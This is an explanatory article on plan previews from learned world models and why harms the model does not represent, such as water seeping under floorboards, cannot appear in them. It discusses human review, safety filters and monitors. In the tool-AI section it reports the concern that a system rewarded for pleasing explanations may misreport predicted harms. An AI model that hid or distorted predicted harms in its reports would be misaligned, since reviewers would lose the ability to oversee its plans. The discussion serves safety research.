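# Unmodeled side effects in plan previews from learned world models

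## World models, plan previews and side effects

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change if a machine takes given actions. Some robots and software agents use one to plan. The planner runs many candidate action sequences through the model, compares the predicted results and picks a sequence. Before acting, the system can also show the prediction to a human reviewer, who approves or rejects the plan. This preview may be a video, a map, a list of changes or a few lines of text.

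Plan previews are attractive because most people can judge a picture of a kitchen more easily than a list of motor commands. But a preview contains only what the model predicts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a planner may report no violations inside its model and still be unsafe if the model omits the event that matters. A reviewer who relies on a preview from that model will miss the event too.

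### From observation to verdict

Three short formulas describe the path from the sensors to the preview:

z = E(y)

z′ = f(z, u)

preview = D(z′)

Here y is the observation, the data from the sensors. The encoder E compresses y into the latent state z, the model's internal summary of the situation. The learned dynamics f take z and an action u and return z′, the predicted next latent state, and D turns z′ into something a person can read. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use nearly the same scheme in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, except that their f returns a random draw, since the same action can have more than one outcome.

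A plan has many actions, so the model applies f repeatedly and feeds each predicted latent state back in. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. The model uses real observations only at the start of the rollout.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system whose steps are easy to follow. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to bring a cube to a target position. The encoder turns a camera frame into a latent state of 192 numbers. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) renders the same kind of latent state as a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which takes about 150,000 numbers.

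The training determines which information survives this compression. Maes and colleagues train the encoder and the dynamics together, with a penalty on the gap between the predicted next latent state and the one the encoder computes from the real next frame. A second term stops the encoder from mapping every frame to the same point, which would make prediction trivially perfect. Neither term requires the latent state to record everything in the room. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) cite a result that an encoder can minimize a similar prediction objective while discarding every unstable mode of the system, meaning every motion that grows unless something corrects it. Other builders use a ready-made image encoder and leave it unchanged. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes dynamics learned on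 top of such an encoder as using a representation suited to general use rather than the task. Information can also be missing because no sensor picked it up. Mootz and colleagues observe that a second encoder could recover what the first one dropped, but not what the observation lacks.

In *LeWorldModel*, the user supplies a picture of the goal, the encoder converts it into a latent state, and the planner searches for the action sequence whose rollout ends closest to that state, measured by squared distance. The planner samples a batch of action sequences, keeps the best, samples a new batch near those, and repeats. In the version that Bansal and colleagues ran for comparison, the planner sampled 300 five-step candidates in each of 30 rounds, which required 45,000 predicted transitions for one plan. The planner discards nearly all of the 9,000 candidates, and nothing outside the latent state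 affects which one it keeps.

In such systems, the renderer D is often trained after the world model. Maes and colleagues trained their model without requiring it to reproduce images, then trained a decoder to see what the latent states contained. Their decoded rollouts keep the overall scene but lose some finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. Bansal and colleagues also built decoders only for inspection, and their controller's actions do not depend on them. A preview of this kind is decoded from the latent rollout, and the planner does not use it.

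A preview can describe a change without showing an image of it. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents a model for agents that operate ordinary software. Before an agent takes an action, the model predicts what the screen will contain afterward. The agents benefited more from knowing the structure of the change, for instance that a dropdown menu had appeared, than from an exact image of the icons in it.

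The last step is to judge the predicted outcomes. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), a robot picks and places objects in a toy kitchen. A decoder turns the predicted latent states back into images, and a vision-language model (a model that takes in both pictures and text) rejects plans whose images suggest a danger such as a collision. It then selects the outcome that best fits the user's intention. A human reviewer in its place would see the same images.

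Approval of a rollout also covers only part of what the robot may go on to do. Errors accumulate as a rollout gets longer, so Maes and colleagues let the robot carry out only the first part of a plan before it observes the scene again and replans. Bansal and colleagues show why this helps with an example from a two-room maze. Their world model was accurate for the first block of actions, but then predicted that the agent would stall against the dividing wall. With replanning, the real agent went through the doorway and reached its goal. But a reviewer who approved the original rollout has not seen the later plans, so a builder has to decide whether each of them needs its own preview.

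### Side effects and the broken vase

A side effect is a change in the real world that results from carrying out a plan but is not part of the plan's goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, emphasize the real world in their definition because an inaccurate model may fail to predict a change that actually happens. They also don't require the change to be bad. A robot that leaves faint tracks on a carpet has caused a side effect even if the owner doesn't mind.

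The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even if the straight path saves just two seconds, because the vase counts for nothing in the objective. An objective that concerns one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything in a room that should stay as it is.

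A goal picture like the one in *LeWorldModel* can help penalize some side effects. If the vase is upright in the picture but broken in the predicted final state, the two latent states may differ, and the plan then scores worse. This works only if the encoder retains information about the vase, and only for the final state, since that planner does not score intermediate states.

Whether a preview helps depends on the model. If the model represents the vase and predicts its fall, the preview shows the pieces on the floor and the reviewer can reject the plan. The designer then doesn't have to think of every fragile object in advance, because the reviewer only needs to recognize the damage when it appears. Klassen and colleagues see a similar opportunity for planners, since a learned model with a rich vocabulary may represent side effects that the person who wrote the goal never thought of. One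 way to use this opportunity is an impact penalty, which lowers a plan's score for changing the world more than the task requires.

The same paper lists two ways the model itself can fall short. It may have no variable for the thing that changes, or it may have the variable but the wrong dynamics, as when a model includes vases but has learned that they stay upright in a collision. Both lead to an unmodeled side effect, meaning one that the world model does not predict.

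*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes two incidents involving household robots. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another in South Korea locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the manufacturer had sold the product in Asia. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute such side effects to the practical limits of any model, whether written by hand or learned from data. They also note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that the scratch is unwanted. A person reviewing a plan preview can recognize that the scratch is unwanted, but only if the preview shows it.

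### The mopping robot

In an invented example, a robot mops the wooden floors of an old house. Its world model tracks dirt, furniture and the water on the surface, but has no variable for water that seeps between the boards and collects underneath. The goal is a clean, dry kitchen floor, and the planner has found two plans that reach it. One uses half a liter of water and goes over each part of the floor twice with a damp mop. The other spreads five liters, lets the dirt soak and mops once, which takes less time.

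In both rollouts the dirt disappears, the furniture stays in place and the surface water falls to zero, so both previews correctly end with a clean, dry floor. After the five-liter plan, the kitchen will look exactly as it did in the preview, partly because some of the water has gone through the joints, and the boards will swell some weeks later. The model correctly learned from its data that surface water goes away after mopping, but it had no way to represent where the water went. A reviewer who knows old houses might object to five liters if the preview mentions the amount, but that objection would come from their own knowledge of floors. If the objective gives any weight to time, the planner will rank the wetter plan first.

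The model may predict a harm that the preview then shows. For example, if the robot is about to tip over a chair, the model predicts the fall and the video shows the chair on its side. The model may also predict a harm that the preview does not show. Its latent state might represent a puddle spreading behind the refrigerator, out of view of the video's camera. Getting a model to report such things truthfully is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Finally, the model may not predict the harm at all, as with the seepage. A better camera angle or sharper video would not reveal such a harm, because the rollout does not contain it.

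A reviewer can't tell the puddle from the seepage, because neither appears in the picture. Bansal and colleagues offer a partial way to distinguish such cases after the event. They compare three rows of images: the actual frames, the same frames after encoding and decoding, and the decoded rollout. They attribute any difference between the first two rows to the decoder, and the remaining difference between the second and third to the world model's prediction. This works well in the two-room maze, where the decoder is nearly exact. In a second task, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the decoded images are blurry, so they use them to judge the block's position and not fine detail.

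Attributing this to the decoder is a little hasty, however, because anything the encoder dropped will also be missing from the second row. A more direct check is to train a small network, called a probe, to read a given quantity from the latent state. Maes and colleagues did this for the angle of the block, and their best probe's values correlated with the true angle at 0.99, so the latent state contains the angle whether or not a picture shows it clearly. Comparing the images would not reveal the seepage, because the camera never sees water under the boards and all three rows would agree. A probe would be trained to detect it only if someone thought of measuring moisture there.

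### Three statistical tools

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let L be a label that marks a situation as safe or unsafe, and y the observation. Then

I(L; y) = H(L) − H(L | y)

where H(L), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and H(L | y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all kitchens have wet subfloors, the uncertainty at the start is one bit. A moisture sensor that always gives the right answer removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. An instrument that leaves the chances at nine to one, one way or the other, removes about 0.53 bits. A photograph of the surface that looks the same over wet and dry subfloors removes nothing. Kim and colleagues divide the result by H(L), which puts it on a scale from zero to one and allows comparison between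 sensors.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from too little relevant training data. In their survey, Wang and colleagues contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. A model trained almost entirely on tile has high epistemic uncertainty about how fast a wooden surface dries, and a few hundred hours on wood would reduce it. But the model may never be able to predict which way a particular drop splashes, however much data it has.

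Conformal calibration sets a warning threshold that keeps the rate of missed harms at or below a chosen level. Suppose a warning system gives every plan a score, higher for more suspicious plans, and the builder has kept aside 99 harmful cases that were not used in training. For a miss rate of at most 5 percent, the builder, following Mootz and colleagues, multiplies 0.05 by 100 (the number of cases plus one), gets five, and uses the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores as the threshold. The system warns whenever a score reaches the threshold, so it misses a new harmful case with a probability of at most 5 percent. With fewer than 19 harmful cases, the method cannot give a 5 percent guarantee.

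The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and could have appeared anywhere among them. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of held-out cases, so the miss rate with one unlucky set can be higher than 5 percent. It limits only misses, so a system with poor scores has the same 5 percent limit but typically gives more warnings about safe plans.

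## Proposals to have people approve plans by their predicted consequences

### Tool AI

The idea of reviewing an AI's plans by their predicted consequences is older than any system that could produce a useful preview. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which computes a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. An agent, by contrast, would compute the best action and then carry it out. The suggestion was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of smarter-than-human AI, and Karnofsky also sketched it as a short program. In simplified form it reads:

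```
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = evaluate(outcome)
    if this score is the highest so far, keep the action
report(best action)
```

Before the loop starts, the program builds the function `evaluate` from the user's request. The function `predict` is effectively a world model that uses a large, fixed body of data. The last line breaks the best action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions, much as a map application shows the stages of a journey. The person sees the plan and its expected consequences, then decides whether to use it, export it or discard it.

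The person can veto the plan. In an example from the debate that followed, an AI is asked to prevent human suffering, and the most efficient plan might be to kill everyone. An agent would start carrying out that plan, whereas a tool would display it to the user, who would be horrified and could correct the objective.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that all the difficult parts of the program are unspecified: how it would understand what the user wants, how it would predict outcomes, and how it would search, since no real planner can try every possible action. Karnofsky had assumed a predictor as good as a human but running on faster hardware. Yudkowsky doubted that speed would be enough, because it took people about thirty years of mathematics and programming to show that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer.

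Yudkowsky focused mostly on the final step, the explanation to the user. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a pawn move only with a search tree of billions of positions, which nobody can read. If the designer therefore rewards the system for explanations that people understand or like, the system may select reports for their effect on the reader. A false prediction might score well because people who believe it will bring about the outcome that the objective favors. Other participants worried that the system could summarize a plan to kill all humans as "cure all humans."

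These objections mostly concern distorted reports, in which a harm the system has predicted is hidden or unreadable. The SmartVault, a later thought experiment in which people approve plans by watching predicted footage of a guarded diamond, concerns the same kind of failure. Harms missing from the prediction itself received much less attention. Yudkowsky listed the world model among the unspecified parts, but the failures in his examples generally occur after the prediction. Both the score and the report depend on what `predict` returns, so even a report that matches the prediction could leave out the water under the floorboards.

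Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software doesn't ask for approval. A car applies its stability control without consulting the driver, because human advice would come too late or take more effort than it is worth. Any review step adds delay and effort, and the later proposals differ a good deal in how they try to reduce them.

### Judging imagined behavior

Collecting human judgments in advance can reduce how many are needed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, in which a person labels imagined behavior and a reward model learns to predict those labels. The reward model then scores the agent's plans, so the person does not approve each one.

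The method begins with data. An agent acts at random in a training environment, and the recordings train a generative model of where episodes start and how actions change the situation. This model can assign a likelihood p(τ) to any trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions. ReQueST then searches for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J estimates how useful a label for the trajectory would be. The constant λ controls how strongly the search prefers trajectories that the generative model considers likely. At λ = 0 the search may propose anything that the representation can express.

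Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J to find trajectories for the person to label. The first looks for trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The second looks for the highest predicted reward, which exposes behavior that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger, and the fourth looks for trajectories that differ from everything the person has labeled so far. The person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model learns from the new labels, and the cycle repeats. It can stop once the person is satisfied with what the system presents as its best and worst behavior. The agent then plans with the dynamics and rewards it has learned.

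In the experiments, programs with access to the true reward took the place of people. In one task, an agent moved around a square that contained a goal and a trap. During training it started in the corner far from the trap, but in the test it started near the trap and had to go around it. The reward model from ReQueST recognized all unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could get feedback only on places the agent had visited. Their reward models recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents got caught in the trap 75 percent of the time.

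The simulated user knew where the trap was and supplied the knowledge that it was dangerous. The method only had to propose a point inside the trap, which it could do without any record of what happens there. In this task the state is just a pair of coordinates. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand and set λ to zero, and each question showed a single jump from the starting corner to some point in the square. The method was not expected to succeed if the questions had to be feasible moves from that corner, and the researchers describe the setup as a sanity check.

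A test with handwritten digits shows the dependence on data more clearly. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the generative model learned from all ten. Reddy and colleagues note that this enabled ReQueST to synthesize the digits missing from the training environment. A household robot would need something similar, such as footage of accidents that never happened during its own exploration.

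In the third task, a car racing game, the generative model learned from images recorded during random driving. The lowest-reward questions showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible, so the recordings must have included enough examples of this for the model to generate it. The questions worked best when they stayed realistic. With λ at zero, the search for novelty took the car to the blank area at the edge of the map. A trajectory can therefore be very different from earlier ones without showing any hazard that the model has not learned to represent.

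Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and the simple environments with first-person video of a 3D arena. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In another it had to avoid two red blocks, because the distance between them encoded the reward signal and moving them would corrupt it.

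Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to look at everything and stay out of danger. A world model was trained on their recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours watching short clips generated by the model and drawing a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The finished agent generated 128 rollouts, carried out the first 50 actions of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then planned again.

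In the arena without walls, the whole procedure led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. The ReQueST agent ate two on average, and all the falls during its training were mistakes that contractors made while exploring.

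As a control, Rahtz and colleagues also discarded every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained a new world model on the rest, and had contractors judge new clips. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so the world model did not need accidents in its training data.

But the edge and the blocks were still visible in the safe recordings. The instructions told contractors to draw the lowest possible value as soon as the agent came close to either, so they could mark the danger without seeing a fall. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies to some extent on such near-unsafe states. Their counterexample is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing goes wrong until the grip opens. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes. The seepage under the old kitchen floor is a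 harder case than the cup because nothing in the video shows that danger is approaching.

How often an event occurs also matters. Only about 10 of the 500 clips from random actions showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors could give only the labels good, neutral and unsafe, this was too few for the reward model to learn the task properly. Smooth curves helped because they gave credit for approaching an apple. If a side effect is rare and nothing visible leads up to it, the reward model would have few examples to learn from, and smooth curves would not help in this way.

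The generated video had several faults. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long rollouts sometimes turned into a jumble of colors. If the red blocks were not in the first frame, the world model could place them at arbitrary positions, so the researchers chose starting points from which the blocks were easier to see. A misplaced block can mislead a reviewer by suggesting a collision that won't happen and leaving out one that might.

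The contractors' rule for unreadable clips would also be a bad one for approving plans. When a clip was too blurry to interpret, they were to draw a zero, the value for a situation with nothing good or bad in it. That may be reasonable when hundreds of clips train a reward model, but a reviewer with one real plan shouldn't treat an unreadable preview as harmless.

Rahtz and colleagues also considered running the finished agent inside the world model as a final approval step before deployment. They concluded that their rollouts were not good enough for this, because the model did not reliably stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely. Their success is therefore much stronger evidence that imagined behavior is useful for training than that a preview can certify an agent as safe.

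### Correcting plans and forecasting them

ReQueST changes the agent's idea of what is good, but a reviewer may notice that the agent is wrong about the world. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes world models that people can correct in words. The agent imagines a solution, presents it as a plan, and waits for feedback before acting. The person can suggest better actions or describe how the environment really works. If someone tells a robot that the floor is slippery, the correction enters the world model and affects every task that the robot plans with it.

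Their test uses a game on a ten-by-ten grid. The player must fetch a message and bring it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A short manual describes the three characters, for instance that an approaching ferry is a deadly adversary. The world model has to connect these words with the symbols on the grid. The player earns 0.5 points for fetching the message and another point for delivering it. Touching the enemy loses one point and ends the game.

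No people took part in the planning experiment. The manual stood in for the description a person would give, and expert programs supplied the better actions. The agents learned only inside their world models, not in the real games. In the hardest setting, the characters appeared in new combinations and with new roles or movements. There, agents whose world model used the manual earned an average of 0.62 points in the real games, against −0.21 for agents whose world model did not use it. Both groups received action advice from the same near-optimal expert, so the difference came from the better world model. Agents whose world model had a perfect reading of the manual averaged 0.91.

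In one example, a whale carried the message and chased the player, but the model without the manual treated it as an enemy and predicted that touching it would end the game. A reviewer who believed this rollout would reject a good plan. If the model instead treated an enemy as a messenger, the preview would show no problem with a plan that ends in a collision.

The published accuracy figures give a reviewer more information about false alarms than about omissions. In the hardest setting, the best manual-reading model was correct on 70 percent of the rewards and penalties it predicted and 71 percent of the game endings. The model without the manual was correct on 15 and 28 percent. These percentages are precisions, so they cover only the events that appear in a rollout. A reviewer would also need to know what share of real collisions the rollouts left out, which Zhang and colleagues do not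 report.

Language feedback can repair one of the two defects that Klassen and colleagues distinguish. If the model has the wrong dynamics for the whale, a sentence can correct them. But the model represents each situation as three characters with positions, and each line of the manual describes one of the three, so a sentence about a hole in the ground would not correspond to any character. Even with better language understanding, the person would have to know about the problem already, because a preview that looks fine does not prompt them to mention the hole.

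A plan can also help people anticipate what an agent will do, even if they don't correct it. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Neural networks made the forecasts, so the results show how much information a plan contains, not how well a person would use it. Each network had to predict the agent's next five actions exactly, and whether the agent would step on a particular blue tile within five moves. The researchers chose the tile at random and it had no effect on the game, so it served as a simple substitute for an event that matters to an observer but not to the agent's reward.

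MuZero is an agent that uses a learned model to search through possible futures. Access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of the forecasting network's action forecasts from 40 to 87 percent. Some errors are expected because MuZero searches again after every move and may abandon its earlier plan. For agents without an explicit plan, Chung and colleagues ran a copy of the agent inside a learned world model and gave the network the result. When the world model was accurate, this worked even better than using MuZero's plans.

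Chung and colleagues then deliberately made the world models worse. One version was much smaller, and the other tests used environments that the model could not predict properly, for example because a quarter of the agent's actions failed at random. Forecasts of actions generally degraded less when they used plans than when they used simulations. Neither approach was consistently better for forecasting the blue tile. The researchers suggest that a planner can choose sensible moves without predicting every feature of the future, but the tile can be forecast only if the predicted future includes it.

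In a sample rollout from the smaller model, the blue tile disappeared from the predicted frames, which Chung and colleagues attribute to the model's limited capacity, and a box passed through a wall. This happened even though they had added a training term for reproducing the whole picture so that the model would keep features irrelevant to reward. A reviewer may therefore see an agent repeatedly take the actions its preview showed and still have little evidence about side effects, because a preview can predict the actions correctly and omit some of their consequences.

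### Scoring generated robot videos

Since 2025, researchers have used large video models to simulate real robots well enough for people to judge the results. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 ways to check robot behavior, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) use the term "outcome preservation" for a property such a video must have, which is that the generated rollout should end in the same success or failure as the real execution. Without it, a video can show a robot completing a task that the real robot would fail.

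Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested this property on a two-armed robot. They further trained Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and a sequence of future robot poses, the resulting model generates matching video from four cameras at once. A robot policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements, can then act inside the generated world. People watched eight-second rollouts and marked each as a success or failure. These verdicts were used to compare policies, not to approve particular plans for execution.

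The researchers ran eight versions of the policy in the simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction and compared the results with real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately. They also tested unfamiliar scenes, which they created by editing the first image and then reproduced as closely as possible on a real table. Some had a colored cloth as background or an extra plush toy, and others required the robot to handle a new object. The experiments included more than 1,600 real trials in total.

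For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most and extra toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A measure of ranking errors, which weights each wrongly ordered pair by the real difference in success, was 0.06, where 0 is best. Both figures come from only a handful of conditions, so they support the ranking better than any precise estimate.

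The videos also showed why a policy failed. A robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a banana, apparently because bananas were more familiar. A person watching the video can spot this kind of error immediately.

To test safety, Choromanski and colleagues built scenes that would be risky to stage with real people and equipment. They used a language model to filter the scenes, keeping only those that contained a hazard and required both the picture and the request to resolve. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was to grab the block quickly. The generated video showed the gripper touching the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. When the researchers recreated the two scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

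This is the best evidence among these proposals that a preview can reveal a harm before it happens, but it only covers hazards that someone had thought to include. The hand and the scissors were in the first frame, and the video model had to predict how the robot would move around them. In the laptop scene, the person also contributed some knowledge, because anyone who sees a lid close on scissors can imagine the cracked screen whether or not the video shows it. Choromanski and colleagues give examples of predicted dangers that proved real, but they don't report how many videos looked safe when the real robot would have done damage.

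Some of the video model's errors are easy to see. In one rollout, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one. Contact with small objects was often hard to simulate, and the model could not yet generate consistent video from several cameras for a minute or longer. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, but this doesn't show that the model is cautious about side effects. The videos could rank the policies perfectly by task success even if they all left out the same scratch on the table.

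Human scoring is slow, and *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) replaces it with scoring by a vision-language model, GPT-4o. The system generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each for eight robot policies, starting from the opening images of real trials. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the policies' standing on a leaderboard of real-world trials. The whole comparison took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor or the equivalent.

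When an object vanishes halfway through a task in a generated video, the fault may lie with the video rather than the robot. Jeon and colleagues' scoring rules therefore have the judge look for physical inconsistencies in the view from the robot's wrist, where they are most common, and assess progress from the two fixed cameras. On a scale from zero to five, a policy keeps credit for what it achieved before the video went wrong. This is fair to the policies, but a person approving a single plan still needs to know whether a vanished glass is an artifact or a glass that the robot would have knocked off the table.

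The correlation of 0.989 also describes averages. Each policy had about 500 rollouts, and Jeon and colleagues found that agreement with the real leaderboard improved as the number of trials grew. Many errors in individual videos can cancel out when results are averaged. A reviewer approving one plan sees only one or a few rollouts and doesn't benefit from this averaging. A judge scoring task progress also has little reason to report damage elsewhere in the room.

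Wan and colleagues describe the general trade-off as one between availability and credibility. A verdict is available if it is cheap, early and easy to repeat, and credible if a high score is good evidence that the robot did well. Across the methods in their survey, credibility tends to fall as availability rises. Human judgments are expensive but come closest to what people want from the task, so developers often use a limited number of them to train a cheaper judge. In GigaWorld-1, another 2026 project in the survey, annotators rated long generated rollouts on a four-level scale that combined task success with video fidelity, and a vision-language model learned to reproduce the ratings.

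The trained judge can only be as informative as the ratings, and the survey is a little too optimistic about what annotators can see. Wan and colleagues write that when no real rollout is available, a person reads the true outcome directly from the generated one. This is plausible if a cup melts into the table or an arm passes through a wall, because the video is visibly wrong, but not if the video leaves something out and still looks consistent. Given a video of the five-liter mopping plan, a careful annotator would record a clean, dry floor, a successful task and excellent fidelity, and a judge trained on that rating would learn to approve similar plans.

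## Why a harm missing from the model is missing from the preview

### Two situations with the same latent state

A world model computes a preview from the latent state and the plan, so two real situations with the same latent state and plan produce the same preview. Mootz and colleagues give a short proof of the underlying point for safety filters, programs that accept or refuse each action a robot proposes.

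Let x be the real situation, including any water under the floor. The sensors produce an observation y = g(x), and z = E(y) as before. A check that sees only the latent state and the action u returns a verdict r(z, u). Suppose two situations x and x′ have the same latent state:

E(g(x)) = E(g(x′))

Then, for any action, r receives the same input in both cases and must return the same verdict. If the action does damage in x but not in x′, the verdict is wrong for one of them.

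If two situations have the same z, a plan produces the same rollout in both, and the renderer D turns it into the same picture. A person who judges the plan only from that picture will therefore give the same verdict in both situations. Some models sample outcomes at random, so the two previews may differ, but only by chance, and the difference doesn't help the reviewer tell which situation is real.

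Two situations, x and x′, can end up with the same latent state in two ways. If g(x) = g(x′), the sensors recorded the same data, and no encoder can separate the situations. If the observations differ but E maps them to the same z, the encoder dropped the difference, and another encoder might keep it. In the old kitchen, tight and leaky joints might look identical to the camera, or the leaky ones might look slightly darker and the encoder might ignore the shade.

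Watching for longer doesn't always help. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system with two quantities. The encoder keeps only the first, and the second grows by itself once it is above zero. The first could be surface water and the second mold under the boards, with no mold in one house and a trace in another. While the robot does nothing, the surface stays dry in both houses, and the world model predicts this without error, but the mold in the second house keeps growing. Both houses produce the same history of latent states and actions, so a monitor that uses only this history can't raise an alarm in one but not the other. A monitor that compares the model's predictions with later latent states also detects no error.

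The same paper also shows when dropped information does little harm. If safety doesn't depend on the hidden quantity, losing it does no harm. If the quantity shrinks by itself, as moisture does under a ventilated floor, a safety margin can allow for it. If it affects something the encoder keeps, as when wet boards begin to bulge, a monitor can reconstruct it from changes in the latent state. A guarantee is impossible in the paper's construction because the hidden quantity grows, leaves no trace and can do unlimited damage. Those conditions are demanding, but even limited damage can be serious, such as a ruined floor.

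### What the reviewer already knows

Human reviewers have knowledge that a filter lacks. Let w stand for everything a reviewer knows apart from the preview, and let H be the harm, a variable that is yes or no (and not the entropy from the earlier formula). Then

I(H; preview | u, w) ≤ I(H; z, θ | u, w)

The left side measures how much the preview reduces uncertainty about the harm for someone who already knows the plan u and the background w. The right side measures how much the latent state z and the learned weights θ would reduce it for the same person, if they could read both perfectly. The latent state contains information about this particular kitchen, while the weights, which here include those of the encoder and the renderer, contain general information learned in training, such as how fast water spreads on wood. The formula includes the weights because a reviewer can learn something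 about floors in general from a preview, even if nothing in this kitchen looks unusual.

The inequality holds because, for a given plan, the preview depends only on z, θ and perhaps random noise unrelated to the harm. The preview therefore cannot contain more information about H than z and θ together do.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that five liters of water will damage the floor, which is one bit of uncertainty. The reviewer then remembers that the house is a century old and raises the estimate to 80 percent, which leaves 0.72 bits. If the latent state is the same for tight and leaky joints, and the weights contain nothing useful about seepage, the right side is zero. The preview shows a dry floor whether the joints are tight or leaky, so the reviewer's uncertainty stays at 0.72 bits.

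A system that also displays the live camera image gives the reviewer a second source of information, so y must also appear on the right side of the formula. The reviewer might notice the darker joints that the encoder left out. This improvement is easy to make, but it only helps with things that are visible before the plan starts.

The inequality is nearly true by definition, because a picture drawn from a model contains no more than the model does. It holds whether the model represents every harm a reviewer cares about or none of them, so its practical importance depends on how much a given model leaves out. In experiments with wax and rice on a real robot, Kim and colleagues found serious gaps in the model, but the gaps will vary with the model and the harm.

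### Where harms drop out

A harm can disappear at several points between the room and the screen, and each calls for a different repair.

| Where the harm drops out | In the kitchen | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensed | No instrument measures moisture under the boards | A moisture sensor |
| Dropped by the encoder | The camera picks up dark joints, but the latent state has no trace of them | Different training, or a second encoder |
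| Wrong dynamics | The latent state includes the open joints, but the model predicts that water stays on top | Recordings of wet floors, or a correction from someone who knows |
| Beyond the horizon | The model could predict the swelling, but the rollout ends weeks too early | A longer rollout |
| Not rendered | The rollout includes the swelling, but the video shows only the area around the mop | Another view, or a question to the model |

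An error in a robot's internal state can look like an error in its predicted motion. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle. The model then predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses it. A builder who saw only the collision might blame the predicted motion, but better dynamics wouldn't help, because the obstacle was already missing from the internal state when the prediction began.

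A sensor limits how well a robot can perform, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of computation that processes its readings. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive an upper bound on performance from how well the robot could do without the sensor and how much information the sensor gives about the situation. If a robot succeeds half the time without its sensor, and the sensor supplies 0.53 bits, the best possible success rate is 90 percent. The bound also depends on the task. A drone needs almost no information from its depth sensor if one fixed maneuver always avoids the obstacles. Likewise, a camera may give a robot all the information it needs to clean a floor but none about what happens underneath.

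Designers often make the encoder discard information deliberately, because a latent state that includes all the clutter in a camera image can make planning harder. *RePo* (2023) trains a latent state to leave out everything that matters for neither the reward nor the dynamics. *TaskSense* (2026) filters the image before encoding, so that irrelevant content doesn't take up capacity. *StarWM* (2026) also filters out an irrelevant part of the scene, and defines relevance by the designer's chosen objective. If that objective is a clean floor, the wood underneath may count as irrelevant.

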